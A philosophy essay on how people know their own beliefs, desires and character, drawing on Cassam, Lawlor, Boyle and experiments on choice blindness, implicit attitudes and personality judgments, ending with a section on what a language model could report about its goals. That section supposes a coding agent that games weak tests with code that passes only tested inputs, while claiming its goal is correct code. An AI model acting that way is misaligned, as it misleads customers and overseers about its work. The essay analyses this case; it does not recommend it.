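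Tyler Burge tries to supply the missing justification. Marta has a duty to keep her beliefs consistent and in line with her evidence. Burge argues that she can't do this without relying on her judgements about what she believes, so she is entitled to those judgements. But her need for accurate judgements doesn't make them accurate. And if Fricke is right that people can revise their beliefs without knowing that they have them, Marta may not need the judgements as much as Burge thinks.

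Boyle rejects the demand because, according to *Understanding baseless self knowledge*, he thinks the very idea of having "access" to one's beliefs falsifies self-knowledge by building in a kind of alienation from them. If Marta was implicitly aware of her belief all along, she doesn't need a method for discovering it. That leaves the question of whether she already knew she had the belief before she reflected. If knowledge is a kind of belief, then to know that she believes the bank opens on Saturday, she must have a belief about herself, but her original belief is only about a bank. Byrne notes that Boyle sometimes describes reflection as adding no knowledge, but he takes Boyle's considered position to be that it does. If it does, Marta had something less than knowledge before she reflected.

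The problem is easier to solve for avowals, because a person can know something that she herself makes true. Marta knows that she has promised because she knows what she is doing when she says the words. In the same way, she can know that she has committed herself to forgiving Tomas. But she knows in this way only about her commitment from today onward. If he asks whether she had already forgiven him at Christmas, she has to rely on memory.

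None of these accounts covers traits. Loyalty isn't a belief that includes a belief about itself, and it isn't a way of representing anything. If Marta tells her sister "I'm loyal", she may commit herself to standing by her, but saying so doesn't make her loyal. Saying that her resentment has gone doesn't make it go away either, and to find out whether it has, she will have to see how she feels the next time Tomas is late.

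## Inferring one's own desires, values and character

If Marta waits to see how she feels the next time Tomas is late, she treats her feelings as evidence of how much resentment she has left. Inferentialists think people learn about most of their standing attitudes this way, by inferring them from evidence. They disagree about what the evidence is, and about whether people also have to infer what they are thinking and feeling now.

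### How much do people infer?

Gilbert Ryle wrote in *The Concept of Mind* (1949) that people can find out the same sorts of things about themselves as about others, and that "the methods of finding them out are much the same". People learn what a friend believes from what he says and does, so Ryle seems to imply that they learn what they themselves believe in the same way. Byrne doubts that Ryle meant this. If he did, he was wrong about many simple cases, because a thirsty person knows that she wants a drink before she sees her hand reach for the glass.

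Lawlor (2009), in *Knowing What One Wants*, makes the same point about the glass, but she argues that inference is one routine way, among others, of learning what one wants. On her view, people infer their desires from "internal promptings", which include sensations, mental images and sentences that run through their heads. Cassam goes further in *Self-Knowledge and Inference*, a chapter of his book *Self-Knowledge for Humans*. He thinks people normally know their beliefs and desires by inference, from promptings or from conduct.

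In one argument, Cassam says that knowledge of one's own attitudes must rest on inference, inner observation or nothing, and he rejects the last two. Boyle would presumably reply that these options leave out his view, that Marta only makes explicit an awareness she already had. Cassam also counts the transparency method as a kind of inference, which makes his claim easier to accept but less informative.

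Carruthers holds the most sweeping view, which he calls the interpretive sensory-access theory. He thinks that only sensory states are conscious, and that people have to interpret even their current judgements and decisions through "a swift (and unconscious) process of self-interpretation" (quoted in Cassam, *Knowing Your Evidence*). This process draws on a person's circumstances, her recent behaviour and whatever else she knows about her recent mental life. It uses much the same reasoning that people apply to what others say aloud.

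### Katherine

In Lawlor's main example, a young mother called Katherine is watching her son sleep when she hears the words "have another" in her head. The words startle her, and she isn't sure whether they are an instruction, a question or the answer to something she has been considering without realising it.

After that, while putting away clothes her son has outgrown, Katherine notices herself lingering over the memory of how a newborn feels in her arms. She also notices a feeling that could be envy when an acquaintance announces a pregnancy. She might then say to herself "I want another child" and feel settled.

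Lawlor thinks this probably wouldn't settle the question. Katherine has felt wistful for months about her son growing up, so these feelings are nothing new. She may try out the thought "I think I want another" and find that she resists it. If she still feels that there is an answer, she may deliberately replay what she has imagined and notice that the child is always just like her son. She catches herself wishing she could freeze him in time. She may want this child all over again rather than a second one.

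Or she may find that she enjoys imagining a new baby, even the crying and the night feeds. "I want another child" would then explain why she keeps returning to these scenes. Lawlor adds that this conclusion may change what she imagines next. She may begin to feel hopeful and ask how they might manage a baby, instead of whether she wants one.

Lawlor calls Katherine's approach causal self-interpretation, because Katherine asks why she keeps thinking about babies, not whether having one would be sensible. Lawlor admits that no sign is conclusive. Some people find uncertainty so uncomfortable that they cling to their first answer and try to live by it, so feeling settled is weak evidence of being right. Katherine could also keep the baby clothes for a while to see how wanting another child suits her.

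### How much a pang should count

Katherine wouldn't do any arithmetic, but made-up numbers help show what her conclusion depends on. Suppose she either wants another child or is merely nostalgic, and that before she notices anything, the probability that she wants one is 0.3. Then she feels a pang of longing over the clothes. Suppose the probability of such a pang is 0.8 if she wants another child and 0.4 if she is only nostalgic.

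Of 100 women in her position, 30 would want another child, and 24 of those would feel the pang. The other 70 would only be nostalgic, but 28 of them would feel it too. So 24 of the 52 women with the pang would want another child, and the probability that Katherine does rises from 0.3 to about 0.46. The pang should make her take the idea more seriously, but she is still slightly more likely to be only nostalgic.

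The likelihood ratio of a piece of evidence is the probability of that evidence if a hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the rival hypothesis is true. For the pang it is 0.8 / 0.4 = 2. Multiplying the odds by this ratio gives the same answer as counting women:

- Before the pang, the odds that she wants another child are 3 to 7.
- After the pang, they are 6 to 7, a probability of about 0.46.
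- Suppose she then envies her pregnant acquaintance, and that the probability of this is 0.6 if she wants a child and 0.2 if she doesn't. The ratio is 3, so the odds become 18 to 7, a probability of 0.72.

If Kriegel is right about inner awareness, Katherine can know through it that she is having a pang and what the pang is like. But she needs some general knowledge of people and of herself to know how often women who are only nostalgic have pangs like it. A stronger pang isn't automatically stronger evidence. If mothers who are only nostalgic have overwhelming pangs just as often as mothers who want another child, the ratio is 1 and an overwhelming pang should not change her mind at all.

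The last step in the calculation assumes that, whether or not Katherine wants a child, having the pang makes the envy neither more nor less likely. That could easily be false, since a sentimental mood may cause both feelings. Suppose that among nostalgic women who have had the pang, the probability of envy is 0.4 rather than 0.2. The ratio for the envy then falls from 3 to 1.5, and Katherine's final probability should be about 0.56. If one mood fully explains both feelings, the envy adds no evidence and her probability should stay at 0.46.

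A flattering interpretation could do more damage. Suppose Katherine likes to think of herself as made for a big family, and so would take any warm feeling about babies for longing and any twinge of discomfort for envy. She would then report both signs whether or not she wanted another child, so the true ratios would both be 1 and the probability should stay at 0.3. If she used the ratios above, she would arrive at 0.72. She might also overlook contrary evidence, such as her relief at finally sleeping through the night. If that relief were three times as likely in a woman who was only nostalgic, it should bring the probability from 0.72 back down to 0.46.

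Real cases are more complicated, because Katherine may both want and not want a child. Lawlor thinks people are rarely satisfied with that answer, since others soon ask which they want more.

### Whether the feelings are also inferred

Katherine can't reason from a pang unless she knows that she is having one. Cassam compares two ways of knowing that a pig is nearby. Someone who sees the pig doesn't have to think about her visual experience, but someone who works it out from droppings and buckets of half-eaten pig food has to know that those are there. Katherine is working from signs too, so an inferentialist needs to explain how she knows about her pangs.

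She may know her feelings without inference and infer only her lasting desire. This hybrid view suits defenders of inner awareness, and Kriegel treats her case this way. Alternatively, she may infer her feelings as well.

Cassam favours an inferential account of how we know all but our simplest feelings. He doubts that yearning for another child has a distinctive feel that Katherine could recognise just by attending to it, since people yearn for all sorts of things. She has a mixture of images, memories and bodily changes, and she interprets it as a yearning for a child partly because she has been thinking about children lately. Even her inner speech needs interpreting. If she says to herself "I want another one" over the pile of clothes, the words alone don't determine whether she means another child or another cup of coffee. He allows that pain may be an exception, though people are sometimes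 unsure whether to call a sensation a pain until they learn what caused it.

This seems to start a regress, because Katherine must also know what she has been thinking about lately. Cassam answers that she remembers, and that nobody has to explain all knowledge at once. A critic could object that explaining her knowledge of some feelings by her knowledge of others looks circular. Cassam accepts the circle but thinks it is harmless as long as she doesn't need to know already that she has a particular feeling to find out that she has it. He compares it to solving simultaneous equations, where each unknown helps to determine the others.

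That may be right about justification, but the circle makes it easy to count the same evidence twice. If Katherine calls her feeling a yearning for another child because the subject has been on her mind, she can't treat the yearning and her recent thoughts as independent signs. She would be safer starting from a description that assumes less, such as "a pang over the baby clothes".

Cassam's argument also leaves more room for inner awareness than he suggests. He says that Katherine infers the nature of her feeling from "how it feels, together with her background knowledge", so her inference starts partly from how it feels. Giustina and Kriegel could say that she is directly aware of the feeling and needs the background knowledge only to classify it. On that reading, she infers more than the simplest hybrid view allows, but not how the feeling feels. Carruthers could accept this too, provided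 that what she is directly aware of consists of sensations, images and the sound of inner speech.

### Fastidiousness, socialism and love

Philosophers often discuss examples like knowing that one believes one is wearing socks. Cassam calls this trivial self-knowledge and complains in *Knowing Yourself* that many of his colleagues discuss little else. Carruthers, for example, says his book won't deal with knowledge of one's abilities, personality or what would make one happy, although he agrees that such knowledge can make all the difference to a life. Cassam calls this kind of knowledge substantial self-knowledge and thinks it is what people outside philosophy mean by knowing oneself. People who don't know what will make them happy may choose badly, and Cassam thinks it is worse to be unkind while believing that one is kind than simply to be unkind.

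Gertler, in *Critical notice of Quassim Cassam, Self-Knowledge for Humans*, agrees that knowledge of values and character tends to have larger moral consequences. But she points out that an emergency room patient's life could depend on knowing that she feels pain and not nausea. Substantial self-knowledge can also do harm, since a man who admires unkindness may try to become less kind if he discovers that he is kind.

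Cassam thinks people infer their character in stages. His example is Woody, who keeps a tidy desk, folds his clothes at night and spends a lot of time at work labelling documents. A colleague might conclude that he is fastidious, but a man afraid of his boss might label documents just as carefully. Woody can also use his feelings as evidence. He feels dismay and irritation when he pictures his teenagers' bedrooms or remembers leaving his desk untidy, and he concludes that he cares about order. He then has to decide whether he cares enough to be fastidious, or so much that he has a disorder.

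Woody's feelings are good evidence that he is fastidious, because being fastidious partly means being bothered by mess. His filing is weaker evidence, since fear of his boss would explain it equally well. For bravery, conduct is better evidence than feelings. Plenty of people who would do nothing in an emergency could feel a surge of courage when they imagine one, so Marta would learn more from what she did the last time she was frightened. Cassam allows for evidence from conduct, but he is most convincing about traits that consist largely in caring about something. Gertler, citing psychological research, adds that conscious feelings are often a poor guide to deep-seated traits.

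Values can be hard to infer from either source. The British politician Tony Benn asked in an early diary whether he was a socialist. Cassam thinks that Benn needed to interpret his patterns of thought and desire, because it isn't clear what socialist conduct would be. Friedrich Engels, for example, was certainly a socialist, though he drank heavily and lived very well. Racism is more clearly connected with conduct, but a person who treats everyone impeccably might still feel solidarity only with people of his own race. If he asks himself whether race should matter, he will answer no, so he has to notice whose misfortunes upset him to discover the limits of his solidarity.

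Sometimes the best evidence isn't available until something happens. In Proust's novel, Marcel has examined his feelings carefully and concluded that he no longer loves Albertine. Then he learns that she has left, and his anguish convinces him that he was wrong. Martha Nussbaum thinks that the suffering constitutes his love rather than merely indicating it, and that he didn't love Albertine while he was denying it. Cassam replies that a person can love someone while denying it, just as he can be jealous while denying it. He treats the anguish as a fallible sign of love, since Marcel might feel the same on losing someone he depended on but didn't love. Cassam's account seems better, partly because it explains how Marcel's earlier analysis could have missed a love that was already there.

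### "I just know"

Most people would say they usually know what they want without working it out. Lawlor accepts this for simple desires, such as wanting to be over the flu, but Cassam accepts it for hardly any desires. He thinks the inference is often unconscious, so Katherine differs from someone who wants a cold drink only in that her inference is obvious. He adds that a customer who tells a waiter "I'd like something cool to drink" is mainly placing an order and may not be reporting on her mind at all.

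Cassam also distinguishes two senses in which knowledge can be immediate. It is psychologically immediate if a person doesn't reach it by conscious reasoning, and epistemically immediate if her justification doesn't depend on her having justification for other claims. Answering a question without hesitation shows only psychological immediacy. An experienced doctor may recognise measles at a glance, but her justification for the diagnosis still depends on the patient's spots.

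This shows that the objection doesn't refute inferentialism, but it doesn't give much reason to believe in the unconscious inferences. Cassam's main reason for believing in them is that it would be odd if people knew some of their desires by inference and others in a completely different way. Yet it isn't odd that people know some facts about the weather by looking and others by reading a forecast.

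Cassam's treatment of memory has a similar weakness. If someone asks Katherine a few days later whether she wants another child, she may simply remember that she does. Cassam says that she is still inferring, because she assumes that her desire hasn't changed. But she could rely on that assumption without using it as a premise, as with Peacocke's step from judgement to belief.

### Whether inferring a desire is alienating

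Moran objects that inference gives people the wrong kind of self-knowledge. If someone knew only from other people that she felt betrayed, and could neither endorse the feeling nor change it by thinking about it, Moran says the information "may as well be about some other person". He thinks internal evidence, however reliable, wouldn't help either, because ordinary self-knowledge requires her to be able to endorse the attitude for her own reasons.

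Lawlor replies that Moran confuses knowing what one wants with knowing what *to* want. Katherine can ask whether she wants a second child without considering whether one would be good for her family or affordable. She could conclude that she wants one but shouldn't have one. Often she needs to know whether she wants another child before she can decide whether she should have one.

Cassam adds that Katherine may feel the desire is even more her own because it recurs in her dreams and fantasies. He contrasts her with a childless woman who has never been drawn to motherhood but fears she will regret not having children. The second woman persuades herself that she ought to want a child, and perhaps comes to want one. Her desire rests on reasons, as Moran would like, but it may feel foreign to her.

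Moran has a stronger case about beliefs. Suppose a man has to conclude from his own behaviour that he believes government agents carried out the 9/11 attacks, a claim he considers absurd. Something has gone badly wrong, and inferring the belief won't fix the problem. But the inference didn't cause it, because the man was already estranged from his belief, which didn't respond to his reasons. Without the inference, he wouldn't have known about the estrangement.

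### What only Katherine can know at first hand

If Katherine infers her desire for another child, she may seem to have no more authority about it than anyone else. Cassam imagines that her best friend, Melissa, is also wondering whether Katherine wants another child. Melissa can go only on what Katherine says and does, whereas Katherine also has her pangs and imaginings. Cassam thinks the two women reason in the same way and differ only in their evidence.

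Some philosophers think there must be a deeper difference, because people make up their own minds. Stuart Hampshire describes a man who is unsure whether he wants to go to Italy and forms the desire by thinking about it. Since the desire is his own work, he supposedly needs no evidence that he has it. Cassam compares him to a worker who makes models of Buckingham Palace with 27 windows each. She may know how many windows a model has without looking, but only because her models usually turn out as she intends, and she could have miscounted. The comparison is a little unfair to someone who has just decided, since deciding is normally enough for having an intention. It suits lasting desires better, because a man can talk himself into wanting to go to Italy and find a few days later that he doesn't want to. None of this affects Katherine's case, because she is trying to discover a desire, not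 form one.

Suppose Katherine has given the cot away and talks cheerfully about returning to work, so the only evidence of her desire is in her own mind. Melissa would reasonably think that Katherine doesn't want another child. Katherine can tell her about the pangs, but Melissa has to trust that Katherine is being honest and has described them correctly. Katherine doesn't depend on anyone's word that the pangs occurred, and she has this privilege even if she must interpret them to say what they are.

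However, it covers only the evidence, not the conclusion. Once Melissa has heard about the pang and the envy, she can judge how likely each would be if Katherine were only nostalgic, perhaps better than Katherine can. Melissa might remember that Katherine also wept over the baby clothes last year, a week after saying that one child was plenty.

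## Experiments on how well people know their own attitudes and tendencies

The comparison between Katherine and Melissa suggests a way to test for privileged access. An observer sees all the behaviour from which a person could have learned about her own mind, and both then answer the same question about it. If the observer is just as accurate, the person may have had no better source of knowledge. If the person is more accurate, she used something the observer lacked, which could be direct awareness or a private memory or feeling from which she inferred the answer.

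### Reasons for choosing

The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in 1977 that people know very little about what causes their choices. In their best-known study, shoppers examined four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row and said which was best. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. None gave position as a reason, and when the researchers suggested it, nearly all denied that it had mattered. Nisbett and Wilson also described experiments in which observers who knew only the situation gave much the same explanations as the participants. They concluded that participants were mostly drawing on common ideas about why people choose things.

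These experiments tested whether people know the cause of a choice. A shopper could be wrong about why she preferred the right-hand pair and still know that she preferred it. The influence of position is also hard to detect, because it is visible only to someone who can compare many shoppers. About a quarter of the shoppers would have picked the right-hand pair even if position made no difference, so some of those who denied its influence were presumably correct.

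Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, studied a more ordinary kind of reason for a choice, how much each feature of an option counts. They criticise work from the 1970s and 1980s for assuming that everyone weighs all the features of an option, when many people take shortcuts. Their participants, a broad sample of American adults, made 100 choices between pairs of imaginary homes to rent. A table described each home by nine features, such as size, kitchen and nearby traffic.

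In the standard model of such choices, a person gives each attribute a weight, multiplies it by the home's score on that attribute, and adds up the results. Suppose Marta gives size a weight of 0.75 and the kitchen 0.20, and ignores everything else. Home A scores 0.5 for size and 0.9 for its kitchen, so its total is 0.375 + 0.18 = 0.555. Home B scores 0.8 and 0.3, so its total is 0.60 + 0.06 = 0.66, and she should choose B. Given enough of her choices, a computer can estimate the weights that best explain them. The researchers fitted this model and several shortcuts, such as choosing on a single attribute, to participants' choices and compared the results with what participants said they had done.

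The reports were very accurate. Morris and colleagues measured accuracy by the correlation between each person's reported and fitted weights, which is 1 if the two rise and fall exactly in step and 0 if they are unrelated. It averaged 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes, and 0.57 in a third study, in which participants chose between real films and then had to watch the trailer for one of their choices. About half the people choosing homes had used only one attribute, which is easy to report, but without them the averages were still 0.75 and 0.82. Participants were less accurate about their shortcuts. Between 35% and 47% described their whole method correctly, compared with about one in six expected from guessing.

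The researchers then showed new participants all of one person's choices and paid them according to how accurately they worked out that person's weights. The people who had made the choices received no such bonus but still did better. Their average correlation was higher than the observers' by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films. The observers therefore averaged about 0.63 for homes and 0.32 for films, so a person's choices can reveal a lot about what matters to them, but not everything the choosers knew.

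This is good evidence of privileged access, but weaker evidence of direct access. Marta might know that she has always hated small flats and infer that size must have counted heavily. Morris and colleagues haven't ruled this out, but they doubt that it explains much, because people with more experience of renting weren't more accurate, and observers weren't more accurate about people demographically similar to themselves. A simpler possibility is that Marta remembers thinking "too much traffic" again and again, since the researchers told participants at the start to pay attention to how they were choosing. If so, she would be inferring her weights from conscious thoughts that no observer could see, as Lawlor and Cassam would expect.

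The study also tested only the weights people had used a few minutes earlier, when judging options laid out in tables of attributes. The researchers warn that the same people might weigh things differently when renting a real home. Individual accuracy ranged from nearly perfect to worse than chance, and people who described themselves as insightful did no better than others. Researchers have since given language models a similar test.

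### Defending an opinion one didn't give

People expect to be able to state their own opinions, unlike the causes of their choices. For *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (2012), Hall, Johansson and Strandberg stopped 160 people in a park and gave them a survey on a clipboard. Participants rated their agreement with 12 moral statements from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). About half rated general principles, and the rest rated statements on topical issues, such as whether governments should be forbidden to use large-scale e-mail monitoring to fight crime and terrorism.

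The survey secretly reversed the meaning of some of the participants' answers. Some of the statements on the first page were on a lightly glued slip of paper, which stuck to the back of the clipboard when the participant turned the page, revealing the same statements with their meaning reversed. Someone who had marked 9 for forbidding surveillance would turn back to find a 9 for permitting it. The experimenter then asked participants to read out and explain three of their answers, two of which had been reversed.

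Participants corrected 44% of the reversed principles and 50% of the reversed topical statements, including cases where they claimed only afterwards to have felt that something was wrong. Sixty-nine per cent of participants accepted at least one reversal. Three raters who read transcripts of the explanations without knowing the original answers agreed that 53% of participants had argued for the opposite of their original view at least once. People were more likely to notice a reversal when their opinion was strong, but they still missed nearly a third of the reversals where they had marked 1 or 9. Participants who said they had strong moral convictions were no better at noticing reversals.

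The effect also occurs outside politics. According to *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*, the first experiment of this kind asked people to choose the more attractive of two faces and then sometimes handed them the other one. In 87% of these cases, they didn't notice the swap at the time. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* (Taya, Gupta and colleagues, 2014) says that researchers have replicated the effect in various domains.

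Hall and colleagues argue against concluding that these people had no opinions to know about, because that would mean that about half the Swedish population had no real views on the most prominent moral issues of the day. Participants may instead have trusted the form and then looked for reasons to support the answers on it. A form that you filled in a few minutes ago is normally excellent evidence of what you think, and hardly anyone has had their answers to a questionnaire altered.

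If so, people readily accept outside evidence about their own attitudes, and whatever direct access they have is often too weak to override it. But the experiment tests whether people notice a false record of an attitude, not whether they can report the attitude when nobody interferes, so it doesn't show that the original answers were wrong. It also didn't include an observer, so it can't show whether participants would have judged their attitudes more accurately than one.

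### Predicting one's own automatic reactions

Juliet sincerely judges that the races are equally intelligent, but she seems to react to people as if they weren't. Psychologists try to measure such reactions with the Implicit Association Test (IAT), in which people sort words and pictures as fast as they can. If someone sorts faster when pleasant words share a key with white faces than with black faces, psychologists score that person as having an automatic preference for white people. Many psychologists used to think people were unaware of the attitudes behind these scores.

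Adam Hahn and colleagues (2014) asked people to predict their scores on five of these tests before taking them. The tests compared white people with black, Asian and Latino people, celebrities with ordinary people, and children with adults. Goedderz and Hahn (2024) report in *Awareness and Calibration* that the median correlation between a person's five predictions and their five scores was 0.65. In *Awareness of Implicit Attitudes Revisited*, Goedderz, Rahmani Azad and Hahn combined 17 exact replications, and participants in all 17 could predict the pattern of their results. However, Hahn had helped to run or closely supervised all of the replications.

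A participant could predict her scores fairly well without knowing anything about herself, by assuming that she is like most people and that most people favour celebrities and are biased against minorities. Hahn and colleagues therefore compared each person's own predictions with those of a randomly chosen participant, and found that the person's own predictions fitted her scores better. Rahmani Azad, Goedderz and Hahn (2022), in *Self-Awareness and Stereotypes*, found the same for gender stereotypes. Goedderz and Hahn then tested attitudes to baked goods, because there is less of a shared view about them than about celebrities. Their 105 German participants predicted the pattern of their scores about as well as people had for social groups.

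So people aren't only guessing how people in general score. But a random participant is a much weaker control than the observers in the study of homes, since she knows nothing about the person she stands in for. A participant who knows that she likes croissants can infer that she will probably react well to pictures of them. To rule out this kind of inference, the study would need observers who know what the participant says she likes.

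In one study from *Awareness of implicit attitudes*, Morris and Kurdi (2023) followed a procedure very similar to Hahn's with a more diverse group of adults online, and found a considerably smaller effect. In *Awareness of Experimentally Created Implicit Attitudes*, Kurdi, Melnikoff and Morris created new attitudes in 4,448 participants, pushing their automatic reactions and stated opinions in opposite directions. Participants' predictions of their automatic reactions were either unrelated to the real ones or accurate only for people whose reactions and opinions agreed.

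*Awareness of implicit evaluations reexamined* reports eight experiments of this type with 6,794 participants. On average, the direction of people's predictions matched their stated opinions, not their automatic reactions. The association between predicted and actual reactions was 0.35 on a standardised scale among participants whose opinions and reactions pointed the same way, but only 0.06 among those whose opinions and reactions conflicted.

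This study separates access from inference much better than the earlier studies do. If people could directly sense their automatic reactions, the participants should have sensed them when those reactions conflicted with their opinions. It is weaker evidence about how well people know their long-standing biases, because the participants had no history with these attitudes. Juliet has had years to notice her surprise at a clever remark, and she could use that surprise to predict her score even if she has no direct access to whatever produces the surprise.

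The philosopher Jules Holroyd thinks people know their implicit attitudes only by observing their own behaviour. *A Patchier Picture Still* suggests the reply that Hahn's participants predicted their behaviour on the test before there was any to observe. But people often use past behaviour to predict behaviour they haven't yet observed, which is how Tomas's wife can predict that he won't run tomorrow.

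Gawronski and Corneille (2024) reviewed the research in *Unawareness of attitudes, their environmental causes, and their behavioral effects* and concluded that strong evidence of unawareness is "surprisingly scarce", so it would go too far to say that people are simply unaware of these attitudes. A person who correctly infers that she has a bias is aware of it. Goedderz and Hahn add that knowing the pattern of one's biases differs from knowing how strong they are. Their participants tended to call a bias against a social group mild when they would have called an equally strong food preference moderate or strong.

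### Character as friends see it

People experience their traits less directly than their opinions, and their friends have plenty of evidence about those traits. The psychologist Simine Vazire therefore asks when people know their own personality better than their friends do. In an essay for the National Humanities Center, *Bright Spots and Blind Spots in Self-Knowledge* (2010), she explains that people's self-knowledge is hard to gauge without something to compare it with.

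Simine Vazire expected people to judge themselves more accurately than their friends do on traits that are hard to observe, such as anxiety, and friends to be more accurate on traits that people badly want to have or to lack, such as intelligence. WashU's *Others may know us better than we know ourselves, study finds* (2010) describes her test, in which 165 volunteers did tasks that measured each trait without relying on anyone's opinion. The volunteers also rated themselves, and four friends and up to four strangers rated each of them.

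Science 2.0 reported that people were more accurate than their friends about traits like anxiety, while friends were more accurate about intelligence and creativity. Strangers judged extraversion as accurately as friends or the people themselves. Vazire writes in an article for the Association for Psychological Science that friends rated intelligence and looks generously, but still gave higher ratings to people who were cleverer or better looking. Self-ratings of these qualities had almost no relation to reality.

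Later work supports the general idea more strongly than some of its details. Beer and Vazire (2017), in *Evaluating the predictive validity of personality trait judgments*, recorded 87 people's daily lives over two days and found only modest effects. *Believing in one's abilities* describes a series of studies in which friends often judged a person's verbal intelligence better than the person did, but both had some insight into the person's creativity. *An other perspective on personality*, which combined the results of many studies, found that other people's ratings predicted academic achievement and job performance substantially better than self-ratings did.

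None of this shows whether people know their traits directly or infer them, because the friends didn't have the same information. Someone who has felt nervous before hundreds of parties has better evidence that she is an anxious person than her friends do, and she could infer the trait from that evidence. Cassam thinks Woody discovers that he is fastidious in roughly this way. People judge their own intelligence less accurately than their friends do, even though they have access to all their own thoughts. Extra evidence evidently doesn't help much when a person has a strong stake in the answer, as Katherine would if she liked to think of herself as made for a big family.

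### What the philosophical accounts can take from this

These experiments neither test nor undermine Kriegel's claims about inner awareness, because nobody in them reported what an experience was like while having it. Where people judged themselves more accurately than an observer or a friend did, as with their weights and their anxiety, they plausibly had conscious thoughts or feelings to draw on. This is what one would expect if inner awareness supplied evidence about lasting states without extending to the states themselves.

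Boyle could explain the result about weights differently. He might say that if Marta treats size as what matters in a home, she is already implicitly aware of doing so, and her report only makes this awareness explicit. An observer has no such awareness. Both this explanation and an inference from private thoughts predict that Marta will do better than the observer, so the informed-observer test can't distinguish between them.

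The reversed survey raises a problem for using the transparency method to find out what people already think. If participants explained their answers by thinking about surveillance, they often did not return to the view they had expressed minutes earlier. Byrne can say that they knew what they believed by the time they finished arguing, and Moran can say that they had made up their minds. Both may be right, but then participants used the method to arrive at an opinion that the reversed survey had helped to create. Roche's restriction against new information doesn't obviously solve this problem, because participants didn't know they had received any.

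Automatic reactions are less of a problem for Bilgrami and Coliva, since they never claimed that people have special knowledge of mere dispositions. The survey is harder for them. Someone who sincerely defends a view seems to commit herself to it, but she defended it because she thought she already held it. The experiment couldn't show whether she would have stood by the view the following week, because Hall and colleagues explained the trick to everyone at the end. They suspect that some of the new opinions might otherwise have lasted.

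Carruthers takes findings like these as support for his view that people know even their current thoughts by interpretation. But errors show only how people reach wrong answers, and people may reach right answers in another way. Accurate reports don't refute his view, because interpretation can be accurate.

These methods also need an independent measure of whatever people are reporting. Researchers can check a report about homes against 100 recorded choices, and a predicted bias against a reaction-time test. Marta's friends would have no comparable way to check whether she really wants another child. They could watch what she does over several years, but by then her wish might have changed.

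## What a self-representing AI system could report about its goals

Researchers can check some of a language model's claims about itself much faster than Marta's friends could check hers, because they can give the same model thousands of tasks without it changing between them. They can also read and alter its internal states while it answers. Nobody has shown that any AI system has internal states that represent themselves, as Kriegel thinks conscious experiences do. If one did, would it be in a good position to report its goals?

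### How a language model produces text

A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words, and scores every possible next token. For each input, it uses its weights, the numbers set during training, to compute temporary values called activations. A stack of layers updates the activations at each token, and the last layer's activations yield the scores. This process is called a forward pass. The model then adds a token to the text and runs again, so a paragraph takes many passes. Later passes can use activations from earlier tokens as well as the text, but the weights normally stay the same.

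Suppose, to simplify greatly, that one activation is 0.3 times the number of tests a prompt mentions. If the prompt mentions two tests, the activation is 0.6. The weight of 0.3 determines the activation for any other prompt. But nobody could work out the weight from the 0.6 alone, because a weight of 0.6 and a single test would give the same result.

### From passing activations to lasting tendencies

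The reason for doubting that self-representing activations would reveal a model's goals goes like this:

1. Inner awareness reaches only states that are occurring, if Kriegel is right about its limits.
2. The goals that matter for predicting what a system will do are tendencies across situations.
3. In a language model, the weights fix such tendencies, which show only over many inputs. The candidates for occurrent states are the activations computed for one input.
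4. So even if some activations represented themselves, the model would not thereby be aware of its goals.

In the simplified example, an activation that represented itself perfectly would represent the 0.6 and not the 0.3.

The word "thereby" matters because the model might still know its goals in some other way, as Marta may know that she is loyal by remembering what she has done. The tendency also belongs to the model in a particular set-up rather than to its weights alone, because how an AI agent behaves depends partly on its instructions, tools and stored notes.

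A model uses its weights in every pass, so its tendencies may always be in use, but each pass applies the weights to one input and exercises a tendency only in that situation. Similarly, when Marta exercises her loyalty on one phone call, that doesn't reveal what she would do about the next.

### A coding agent

Suppose a company has an AI agent that writes software. Its training rewarded it whenever its code passed automatic tests. A customer asks what the agent is trying to do, and it answers, "My goal is to write correct code."

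The reward doesn't settle whether this is true. Writing correct code is usually a good way to pass tests, so the training might have produced an agent that tends to write correct code, one that tends to do whatever passes, or something less tidy. It also depends on what the answer means:

- It could describe a current aim. Then it is true if correctness is guiding the agent's work on this task, for example if the agent is choosing between designs by asking which would handle every input.
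- It could avow a commitment. Then it is true if the agent can bind itself to a standard by saying so, as Coliva thinks people can, and perhaps only if it is also prepared to criticise itself for falling short, as Bilgrami requires. An agent that noticed its code worked only on the tested inputs, and went back to repair it, would show some of this.
- It could describe a tendency across tasks. Then it is true only if the agent generally writes correct code, including when incorrect code would pass.

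Suppose the agent does 1,000 tasks. In 950 of them, the tests would catch any mistake, and the agent writes correct code every time. In the other 50, code that merely returned the expected answers for the tested inputs would also pass, and the agent writes code like that in 40 of them. Its code is correct in 960 tasks, or 96%, but this is weak evidence for what it told the customer, because an agent that cared only about passing would have done equally well on the 950. In the 50 tasks where the two goals could lead to different code, it wrote correct code 20% of the time.

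So the agent's answer would be badly misleading about its tendency, though on most days it might have been true of its current aim. A self-representing activation could help only with the current aim. While the agent compares designs, some activation might represent both itself and the requirement to handle every input, but it would not include what the agent would do tomorrow with a weaker set of tests.

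### Objections

Agents often represent their current goals and can report them. The goal may be in a customer's instruction, such as "make sure this handles every input", or in a plan the agent wrote for itself. But the same plan could come from an agent that writes correct code for everyone or from one that does so only when told to, so reporting the plan doesn't reveal which disposition the agent has. Reporting a written instruction or plan also takes no special awareness, since anyone who has the text can read it.

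An agent might also describe its tendencies accurately without being aware of them. The weights that make it exploit weak tests could also make it answer, "I sometimes write code just to pass the tests." The argument allows this, and researchers have tested for such accuracy by comparing models' descriptions of themselves with their behaviour. But any accuracy would depend on how training had linked the descriptions to the behaviour, and it may not have linked them at all. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, mentions a model that correctly calls itself a transformer-based language model only because training taught it to. The coding agent could have learned its answer in the same way, and would then keep giving it even if its code got worse.

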